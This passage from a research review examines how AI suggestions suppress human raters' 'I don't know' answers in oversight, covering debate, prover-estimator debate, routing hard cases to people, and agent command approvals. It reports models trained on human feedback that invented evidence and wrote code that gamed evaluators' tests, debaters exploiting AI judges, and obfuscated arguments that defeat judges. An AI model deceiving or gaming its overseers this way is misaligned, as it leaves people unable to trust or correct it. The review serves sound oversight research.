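| Reading, from ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models trained on reading questions made more consistent arguments and invented more plausible evidence. One defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 27% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy.

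The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback because the reward came from an automatic check. Wen and colleagues designed the check to imitate evaluators' habit of trying a few easy cases, so it's not very surprising that the model learned to pass them. The reading models learned from human judgments, but they were small models from 2023, and the evaluators had little time. A limited search found no replication with current models.

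One response is to have another AI point out the flaws. OpenAI researchers studied AI-written critiques in 2022 and built a bug-finding assistant called CriticGPT in 2024. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Finding more flaws also meant inventing more that weren't there. The same search found no newer trial of critique assistants with human raters. The research questions in the second confirmation-bias study had a similar purpose. They told people what to check in the AI's answer, but they didn't help.

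A critique could make a rater more or less willing to abstain. It might reveal a problem that the rater cannot resolve, and so give them good reason to answer "can't assess". Or it might give an undecided rater a ready-made reason to call the output wrong. A study that measures only accuracy can't distinguish these effects.

### How the studies scored doubt

The studies handled undecided raters differently. Wen and colleagues counted "I'm not sure" as not approving the output, so it was scored as correct when the output was wrong and as an error when the output was right.

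| Study | How raters could express doubt | Score if the output was right | Score if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | "Can't confidently assess" | Wrong | Wrong |
| Recchia and colleagues, discussion with AI | A probability of 50% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | A probability of 50% | Half right | Half right |
| Wen and colleagues | "I'm not sure" | Wrong | Right |

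Suppose a rater would have been unsure about a wrong output, but a fluent explanation persuades them to approve it. This change adds an error in the study by Wen and colleagues and lowers the rater's score by half a point in the online research study. It makes no difference in the other two studies, which would have scored the unsure answer as wrong anyway.

This matters for the DeepMind finding that evidence helps when the AI is right and does no harm when it is wrong. If unassisted raters abstained on 8% of the hard sentences, and the evidence led them to adopt the AI's verdict every time, measured accuracy would rise by 8 points when the AI is right and stay the same when it is wrong. But 8% of the ratings on the AI's mistakes would have changed from "can't assess" to a wrong verdict, and this harm would not appear in measured accuracy. The actual changes were 8.0 points when the AI was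 right and 2.5 points when it was wrong.

The evidence may still have been useful. The researchers asked raters to avoid abstaining, so 8% may be too high. Raters can also learn something from a good quotation even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. But the published figures can't show how much of the gain came from better judgment and how much came from raters no longer saying "can't assess".

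Some raters recorded as giving a verdict may also have been unsure. A DeepMind rater who found no evidence either way could choose "Unsupported", which the researchers counted as "Inaccurate". They counted tied votes the same way. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three trained raters, who may have split two to one on some sentences. A rater who answered "can't assess" on such a sentence still got no credit.

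Pay discouraged doubt as well. The programming evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues earned these amounts:

| Answer | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Someone with no idea whether a program worked could expect to earn $5 by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming to be 75% confident and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers deliberately discouraged the "unsure" answer, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

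Even so, some evaluators chose "I'm not sure". When Wen and colleagues trained a reading model only to pick correct answers, its explanations remained unconvincing and led evaluators to choose that option. This is the closest these studies come to showing that persuasive AI writing reduces abstention. The evidence is indirect because the training changed the answers as well as the explanations. The researchers also published the breakdown of confidence ratings only as charts.

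The DeepMind study could provide a more direct test without new experiments. Counting the "can't assess" answers in each of the ten conditions would show whether evidence reduced abstention less than the AI's judgments did.

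## What do oversight protocols lose if the human never declines to judge?

Oversight protocols lose a warning that people can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones. The other losses depend on the protocol. In debate, a forced verdict can reward the side that caused the confusion. When an AI passes its uncertain cases to people, forced verdicts hide errors that experts might have caught. When a person has to approve an AI agent's actions, an undecided person's click on "approve" looks the same in the records as approval after a careful check.

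### Unsure judges in debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a training method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. If lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, systems trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team. They argued about science fiction stories that the judges had not read, and could reveal short verified quotes. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in "consultancy", where a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

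These judges had to state a probability for each answer, so they could express complete doubt by saying 50%. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. Saying 50% at the start scores −1. Before the penalty for extra rounds, saying 90% scores −0.15 if the judge is right and −3.3 if the judge is wrong.

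When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time but scored only −1.20 on average. They would have scored higher by saying 50% at the start and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 points of the low score. Confident mistakes lowered it more, since a judge who was right equally often but always gave 78% confidence would have averaged −0.76 before the penalty.

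Michael and colleagues hope that recording judges' uncertainty will let debate "fail gracefully" when the arguments become too complex. That requires judges to notice when they can't follow them, but in all four versions of the experiment, judges who felt at least 90% sure were overconfident.

In later studies, AI systems did the debating. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and reported that human judges were 88% accurate with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no expert. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. They had about half the participants start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised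 accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no clear difference.

In both studies, judges had to choose an answer but also reported how confident they were, so the researchers could work out what would have happened if unsure judges had abstained. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Study | Accuracy of all verdicts | Lowest confidence kept | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Accuracy of the dropped verdicts |
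|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 75% | 65% | 94% | About 77% |
| Carro and colleagues | 61% | 85 out of 100 | 28% | 75% | About 56% |

Dropping the less confident verdicts would have discarded many good judgments in the story debates. In the newer study, nearly three quarters of the verdicts were dropped, and these were only slightly more accurate than chance. A developer who trained a model on all the verdicts from that study would train it largely on guesses.

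In the newer study, combining several judges' votes raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident judges produced almost the same gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%. So the confidence ratings were useful for deciding which verdicts to drop, but added little when votes were combined.

A third study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), suggests that debate may improve judges' calibration more than their accuracy. When 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. The researchers also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Always answering 50%, which amounts to saying "I don't know", would have scored 0.25, so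 judges did worse than that with consultancy and only slightly better with debate.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, however, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real assistant is usually meant to give the right one. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which any oversight protocol had helped human judges more than simply questioning a modern frontier model did.

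### Arguments too long to check

A debater with a false answer may be able to win without convincing the judge of every step, by building an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that human debaters could often do this with physics questions. They called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They then argue for that claim in the same way, and repeat this for many rounds. The resulting argument contains some false claims, but neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long argument that is sound.

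Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a huge number that is known not to be prime but nobody can factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some value X and none above it. One of those claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. A judge could probably see through this example because people know that factoring is hard, but the physics arguments contained no similar clue.

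Suppose an argument has 100 steps and is equally likely to be sound or to contain one fatal flaw. The judge has time to check five steps at random. If there is a flaw, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. If all five steps are fine, the chance that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 51%, so a judge who is forced to give a verdict is nearly guessing. To be 75% sure that the argument is sound, the judge would have to check 67 steps without finding a flaw.

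The honest response after five steps is "I can't tell". A judge who has to choose should accept the argument, because 51% is more than 49%. The debater's average reward then depends on how the protocol scores doubt:

| If the judge finds no flaw in five steps | Average reward for a flawed argument | Average reward for a sound argument |
|---|---|---|
| The judge must pick the likelier side | 95% of a win | A full win |
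| "Can't tell" counts as half a win | 47.5% of a win | Half a win |
| "Can't tell" counts as a loss for the debater making the argument | Nothing | Nothing |

When the judge must give a verdict, a debater who hides one flaw in a long argument is rewarded almost as much as one who is right. Letting the judge abstain halves that reward, but a debater who would usually lose a clear debate would still prefer a confusing one that ends in a draw. The same is true under Michael and colleagues' scoring, where a dishonest debater gets −3.3 if the judge is 90% sure of the correct answer but −1 if the judge is completely undecided.

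Only the last rule removes the reward for confusing the judge, but it also punishes honest debaters whose arguments are long. Someone has to bear the burden of proof when the judge can't tell who is right.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, place that burden on the side making the argument. Their protocol has two AI players, Alice (the prover) and Bob (the estimator):

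1. Alice gives an answer and breaks her argument into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true. He does not have to find the flaw.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until it is small enough for a human to judge.

Alice earns rewards by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. Suppose she makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 points and she gains little. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point, so she no longer benefits from confusing him.

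The protocol rejects some correct arguments too. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win holds only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its claims produce only small doubts about its conclusion. More precisely, if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ.

For example, suppose two thirds of studies show that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong for this conclusion to fail, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ is 100. An honest debater has to find an argument more like the one about the drug studies.

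This is a mathematical result, not an experiment with human judges. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem. The amount of computation Bob needs could also be a problem, because the bound in the proof includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

The theorem also assumes that a human can always answer the small question at the end with a yes or no. The protocol handles doubt between the AI players well, but it doesn't account for doubt in the human judge, and it can't detect when an AI suggestion persuades the judge to answer when they can't tell.

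### Routing the hard cases to people

Many systems let an AI decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people, who can pass the hardest ones to experts. Suppose an AI receives 1,000 items, decides 850 itself with 96% accuracy, and sends the other 150 to human reviewers.

Without suggestions, the reviewers pass 60 items to experts, who are right 95% of the time, and answer the other 90 themselves with 80% accuracy. With the AI's suggestions, they pass only 5 items to experts. Their assumed accuracy is still 80% on the original 90 items, but only 60% on the 55 they would otherwise have passed to experts. The 60% figure is close to the AI's own accuracy on the sentences that Jain and colleagues sent to people.

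| Outcome | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Items passed to experts | 60 | 5 |
| Errors by reviewers | 18 | 40 |
| Errors by experts | 3 | Fewer than 1 |
| Errors by the AI on the 850 items it decided | 34 | 34 |
| Total errors | 55 | About 74 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 92.6% |

Errors on the 150 hard items nearly double, but a manager would probably see an improvement. Reviewers now settle 97% of their queue instead of 60%, and the organisation pays for 55 fewer expert reviews. Overall accuracy falls by less than two points, which the manager can't detect without knowing the correct answers. A small spot check might also miss the change, because an expert checking 20 random reviewer verdicts would find an average of 4 errors when reviewers had no suggestions and between 5 and 6 when they did.

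The change could still be worth making. Sending those 55 items to experts prevents about 19 errors, or one for about every three expert reviews. That is probably worthwhile to prevent a missed cancer, but not a mislabelled customer enquiry. If reviewers with AI suggestions were right on 90% of the 55 items, the change would add only about 3 errors. But the AI sent these items to people because its confidence was low, so its suggestions are unlikely to be that good.

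The losses could also grow if the developer retrains the AI on the reviewers' verdicts, because the AI may become confident in its mistakes and stop sending similar items for review.

### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. The user must approve or refuse before the work can continue, even if they don't understand the command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention.

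A high approval rate doesn't show over-reliance by itself, because most of the requests may be harmless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands and someone who never reads them approves 100%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but this doesn't prove that they check plans more carefully than commands, because they may reject a safe plan when they wanted something else.

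A better test is to plant a command that people ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that the testers approved things they should not have, though it may exaggerate how careless people are with their own work. The testers used a practice environment, so a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. We can't tell how many testers had doubts, because the published results cover only whether they approved.

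Some users stop reviewing altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. This may be riskier than approving each command, but at least the records show that nobody checked, whereas 200 commands approved by a person who didn't read them are recorded as 200 human reviews.

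European law tries to protect the overseer's freedom to say no. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
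- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions.

An overseer who can't tell whether an output is right is allowed to set it aside. But the article is mainly about what overseers are able to do, so a company could provide a working "override" button and train its staff about automation bias, and the staff could still approve everything. Setting aside the AI's output also leaves the original decision unmade, so the right to do so is of little use if nobody else can take the case.

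Under the original 2024 text, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, which for uses such as hiring would last until December 2027 at the latest. These dates may have changed since.

### Does it matter if the AI is better?

As AI improves, human doubt may seem less important. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89.0% of the planted dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

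AI judges also do well in debate studies. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with humanlike personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges without giving them false beliefs, and the models got 85% to 93% of questions right before any debate. If the aim is as many correct labels as possible, replacing an undecided person with a capable AI will often be the right choice.

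AI judges can also be misled. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 84% to 77% after it questioned a stronger model that argued for an assigned answer. Carro and colleagues also cite 2026 work in which training with debate and a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Developers who rely on AI judges still need a way to tell when those judges become unreliable.

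Human abstention can help warn a developer that people can no longer check much of what a new model does, even if an AI's labels are better than theirs. Suppose that people working alone abstain on 5% of one model's outputs and 40% of its successor's because they can't assess them. The developer can see the problem from the increase. If the same people see AI suggestions and abstain on 2% of outputs both times, the developer can't detect the change from the abstention rate.

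Prover-estimator debate might give a similar warning without asking anyone how sure they are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the prover's average reward falls below a known level if it can't find arguments that are both correct and stable. A developer could watch for that during training, provided people still answer the small questions correctly.

If evaluators often abstain because they can't tell, oversight is probably failing. But it may also be failing when they rarely abstain, because people can only report doubts they have. Many of the evaluators misled by Wen and colleagues' trained models presumably had no doubts.

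## Which designs preserve a rater's honest "I don't know"?

Several designs make people less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but researchers have rarely tested whether they also restore "I don't know" answers. The film experiments tested putting money at stake, which raised abstention among people with AI from about 2% to 8% at best. The most promising alternatives are withholding suggestions likely to be wrong, recording the rater's doubt before the suggestion appears, and paying raters for skipping when they are unsure.

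### An assistant that stays silent

An assistant can suggest labels for clear items and leave the ambiguous ones to the rater. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) tested this on phrases from people's descriptions of a laptop or jacket they wanted. To find ambiguous phrases, they asked 30 people to label each one "laptop", "jacket" or "don't know / unsure". They kept 20 phrases that everyone had labelled correctly and the 10 that drew the most "don't know" answers. One of those 10, "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", left 63% of people unsure.

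Another 108 people then labelled the 30 phrases using what they believed was a retailer's software. The software always suggested the right label for clear phrases, but its behaviour on ambiguous phrases differed between three groups.

| Suggestion for ambiguous phrases | Accuracy on those phrases | Said the suggestions had no influence | Trustworthiness rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 76% | 47% | 5.78 |
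| None | 69% | Not reported | 5.72 |
| Wrong label | 42% | 56% | 5.88 |

Compared with silence, wrong labels cost people 27 points of accuracy. Right labels gained them only 7, which could be due to chance. If the software is right about a share s of the ambiguous phrases, people's expected accuracy with suggestions is:

76s + 42(1 − s)

This is above 69 only if s exceeds about 0.79, so an assistant would have to be correct on about four in five ambiguous items to do better than staying silent. The AI in the DeepMind fact-checking study was correct much less often than that on the sentences where it was least confident.

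Silence did not noticeably lower people's trust in the software. However, each group had only about 36 people, and the software was perfect on the clear phrases.

Papenmeier and colleagues measured accuracy, not how often people felt unable to answer, so their results show that withholding a suggestion reduces over-reliance, but not that it restores abstention. It probably does help raters abstain, because an undecided rater then has nothing to copy. But raters could take a missing suggestion to mean that nothing is wrong, like the students who missed events their flight aid didn't announce. The study's instructions explained that the software had been unable to reach a decision, and other interfaces should probably explain this too.

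### Getting the assistant to decline

This design works only if the AI can tell which items to leave alone, and language models have a poor record of declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. In a typical one, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't mention its weight. Larger models were hardly any better at declining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than similar models without it. They often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

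More recent models have the same weakness on some tasks. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked 27 models about features of the video game Minecraft that were too new for them to know. Neither larger nor newer models were clearly better at admitting that they lacked the answer. When the models had no documents to consult, turning on step-by-step reasoning made 8 of 13 models significantly worse and none better. They tended to deny that the feature existed instead, and an undecided rater could easily mistake such a denial for knowledge. (If denials count as declining, the results for reasoning and release date change.)

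Results on general factual questions are more encouraging. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it fails to give the right one. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is 4%. Artificial Analysis (November 2025) reported that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones on the original version of the test.

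The model that knows most isn't necessarily the best assistant for an undecided rater. The published scores imply that Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and 22% wrong. So when they give a full answer, Gemini is right about 93% of the time and Claude about 76%. On questions like these, a rater who answers only when at least 80% confident, and who has no other evidence, could adopt Gemini's answers but not Claude's.

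Developers can also train a model to decline to answer. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small models a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and an amount c in between for "I don't know". On problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, a model trained the ordinary way answered wrongly 79.1% of the time. With c at 0.8, wrong answers fell to 8.9%, while the share of problems the model solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

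With that reward, the model should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. The figures imply that at most two thirds of its answers were right, so it still answered too often. Standard training methods sometimes produced a model that always declined, which would be no use to a rater.

### Judging before the suggestion appears

Another approach is to ask for the rater's own judgment before revealing the AI's suggestion. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this along with other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

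Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice doesn't reliably protect people when that advice is wrong. The general practitioners in the skin-lesion study gave their own diagnosis first, yet wrong AI advice still roughly halved their correct diagnoses. The Romanian radiology residents also rated each image before seeing the AI's output, and they used the "probably benign" category only slightly less afterwards. The radiology study is the closest available test of whether judging first preserves abstention, but it had no comparison group that saw the AI's output from the start.

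Having raters commit to a judgment before they see the AI's label may preserve definite answers better than it preserves "I don't know". A rater who has already chosen "jacket" would have to change that answer to accept a different label, but a rater who has chosen "I don't know" can accept the AI's label without contradicting themselves.

The original abstention stays on record even if the rater later changes their mind. Suppose a rater answers "I don't know" on 30 of 100 items, then gives a verdict on 28 of them after seeing the suggestions. An expert can check those 28 verdicts. If 25 are right, the suggestions were useful, but if only 14 are right, the organisation can discard the new verdicts and treat the items as abstentions. The film experiments could not trace individual abstentions this way.

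The main drawback is the extra time, since each item now needs two decisions. Raters who know that help is coming may also put little thought into the first one. *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again* (Shah and Zhou, 2016) presents a payment rule for workers who answer a question, see a reference answer that may be wrong, and can then revise their own. The paper proves that the rule rewards honest answers at both stages and discourages random first answers and simple copying. Its experiments are numerical, so the rule's effect on raters who have an AI assistant is unknown.

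### Showing the AI's uncertainty

An assistant can also express uncertainty about its suggestion. In 2024, Kim and colleagues found that when an AI used wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." in its answers to medical questions, people were less likely to agree with it and were more accurate. In the DeepMind study, numerical confidence scores did not prevent over-reliance, and showing quotations without a verdict worked better.

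Uncertain wording should restore abstention only if it brings the rater's confidence below their answering threshold. Suppose it lowers the rater's confidence in a suggestion from 80% to 65%. A rater with a threshold of 75% should now abstain, but one with a threshold of 50% should still answer.

Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, showed a model's uncertainty with colour instead of words. They asked 120 people to correct the boxes a model had drawn around objects in driving scenes. For half the participants, the borders ranged from blue, where the model was confident about the box's position, to red, where it was not. The researchers scored each box by its overlap with the correct one (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover).

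The model's own boxes scored 86.9%. People raised this to 88.28% without the colours and 88.98% with them. Average time per image was also 7.2% lower with the colours (24.8 seconds, down from 26.7), although under a stricter analysis this time difference could have been due to chance.

Without colours showing the model's confidence, people mostly edited boxes that the model was already confident about. With the colours, they shifted their effort to the uncertain boxes and edited fewer of the confident ones, which had blue borders. This saves work if the model's confidence is accurate, but when the model is confidently wrong, a blue border makes the mistake harder to catch. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest periodically making people review some of the blue boxes.

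The study did not measure abstention. A simple next test would be to add a "can't tell" button and see whether people use it more on boxes with red borders.

### Warning people about AI errors

Warnings are easier to implement than most other designs, but their effects are inconsistent. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in tissue images. An AI made a recommendation for each of 60 images and was wrong about 10 of them, all with the same 60/40 split between the two colours. The table shows how often people misclassified those 10 images.

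| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations" are correct | 20% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning about errors and bias | 17% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
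| 3 | General warning, but no AI help | 4% |

The first experiment suggests that stating the error rate is better than stating the success rate, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third.

People followed the AI even though most of them knew it made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those with AI help said they had noticed mistakes. On average, they estimated that about 20% of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%. However, they gave these estimates at the end and may have trusted the AI more at the start.

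The warnings did not noticeably reduce accuracy on the images the AI got right, so there is little reason not to use them. But the experiments can't show whether warnings restore abstention, because people had to answer "positive" or "negative" every time.

After switching off the AI, the researchers showed people five images with equal amounts of both colours. The instructions gave no way to classify these images, so people should have abstained. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI were more likely than the unassisted group to classify them in line with the AI's earlier mistakes. A "can't tell" button would have let the researchers measure whether these people had also become less willing to abstain.

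### Paying people to skip

Raters who earn the same amount for every label have no financial reason to skip. Shah and Zhou (2014) showed in *Double or Nothing* how to make skipping worthwhile when a worker's confidence is below any threshold T that the organisation chooses. The organisation hides some questions with known answers among the others and bases pay only on the hidden ones. In the simplest version, a right answer earns 1, a skip earns T and a wrong answer earns nothing. A worker who is right with probability p expects to earn p by answering and T by skipping, so they should answer only if p is above T.

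With a threshold of 80% and a maximum of 10 cents per hidden question, the payoffs are:

| Worker's confidence | Expected pay for answering | Pay for skipping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 cents | 8 cents | Skip |
| 74% | 7.4 cents | 8 cents | Skip |
| 80% | 8 cents | 8 cents | Either |
| 95% | 9.5 cents | 8 cents | Answer |

The 74% row matches the average confidence of people in the film experiments who had AI help and money at stake. The payments in those experiments made answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, so someone 74% sure had reason to answer. Under the payments in this table, that person should skip. No payment rule, however, can make a rater doubt a wrong suggestion that they are 95% sure is right.

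Under the simple rule, a worker who skips everything still earns 80% of the maximum, so Shah and Zhou recommend multiplying the rewards instead of adding them. Each right answer to a hidden question multiplies the bonus by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. With a threshold T of 50% and three hidden questions, the bonus might start at 10 cents and double with each right answer, up to 80 cents.

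Shah and Zhou proved that only this rule both encourages workers to skip questions when their confidence is below the threshold and pays the minimum to workers who get every attempted question wrong. With an 80% threshold and ten hidden questions, someone who skips everything gets about 11% of the maximum bonus. But the rule is harsh on good workers. Someone who answers all ten questions, with a 95% chance of getting each one right, has a 40% chance of losing the whole bonus.

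The experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used nine tasks, such as labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers received ordinary pay for right answers, 35 could skip questions under the multiplying payment rule, and 35 could also say how confident they were. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered. Majority votes were usually more accurate too, often with half as many errors or fewer, at a similar total cost. The experiment introduced the skip button and the new payments together, so it can't separate their effects.

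This is the best evidence that a design can produce useful abstentions, but the workers had no AI suggestions. The rule also needs questions with known answers, which are hard to find when raters are choosing between two good replies.

A skip also discards partial knowledge. Given 20 labels, a rater may be unable to choose between two but know that the other 18 are wrong. In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, Shah, Zhou and Peres let workers select several options and designed payments for this format.

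### Measuring lost abstention

An organisation can hide the AI's suggestions on a random share of items to measure how much they reduce abstention. Suppose raters abstain on 30% of 400 unassisted items but only 3% of assisted items. The margin of error on the 30% is roughly 5 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Without an unassisted group, Vicente and Matute's third experiment would have shown only the 3-point difference between warned and unwarned people, not the gap of about 30 points between people with AI help and people without it.

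Raters who usually work with AI may not behave like people who have never used it. In that experiment, when the AI was off, people who had used it without a warning still made errors on 24% of the images with the same colour mix, compared with 6% for people who had never had help. If abstention habits also carry over, the comparison will understate the AI's effect, as it would if raters secretly used chatbots.

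The comparison can also overstate the effect. If the assistant normally makes no suggestion on ambiguous items, raters may take any missing suggestion as a sign that the item is hard, and abstain more. The interface should therefore distinguish "help is off for this item" from "the AI has no suggestion".

A more direct test is to plant items that nobody could answer. Kirichenko and colleagues made such items by copying mathematics and science questions and deleting the information that came before the final question. They kept the originals for comparison. A fact-checking company could similarly remove the only document that settles a claim, then see whether raters still give a verdict when the AI suggests one.

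Such items are hard to design well because raters may skip an item because it looks broken, or find the answer from a clue the designers overlooked. For their Minecraft questions, Thakur and colleagues searched the older documentation for leaked answers and discarded 21 malformed questions, including one that mentioned a creeper attacking with a diamond sword. They also removed questions with words such as "new" or "recently", which would have revealed that the subject was too recent.

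People can sometimes answer an item correctly even when it makes them unsure. In the laptop and jacket study, people without suggestions labelled 69% of the ambiguous phrases correctly. The test also needs answerable items, because a rater who skips everything would pass a test made up entirely of unanswerable ones.

Organisations should report abstention rates with and without AI help, but the aim is for raters to abstain on the right items, not just more often. Suppose a rater has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 easy items and a 50% chance on each of 40 hard ones. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and a skip scores 0.

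| What the rater does | Items skipped | Selective accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0 | 74% | −4 |
| Skips 40 items at random | 40 | 74% | −2.4 |
| Skips the 40 hard items | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Skips everything | 100 | No verdicts | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same abstention rate but very different scores. A manager who set a 40% target could get either result, since raters could meet it by skipping tedious items. To tell the two apart, the organisation can ask raters for a best guess on a sample of the items they skipped, and have experts check those guesses along with a sample of ordinary verdicts. If the guesses are right less often than the answering threshold requires, raters were right to skip those items.
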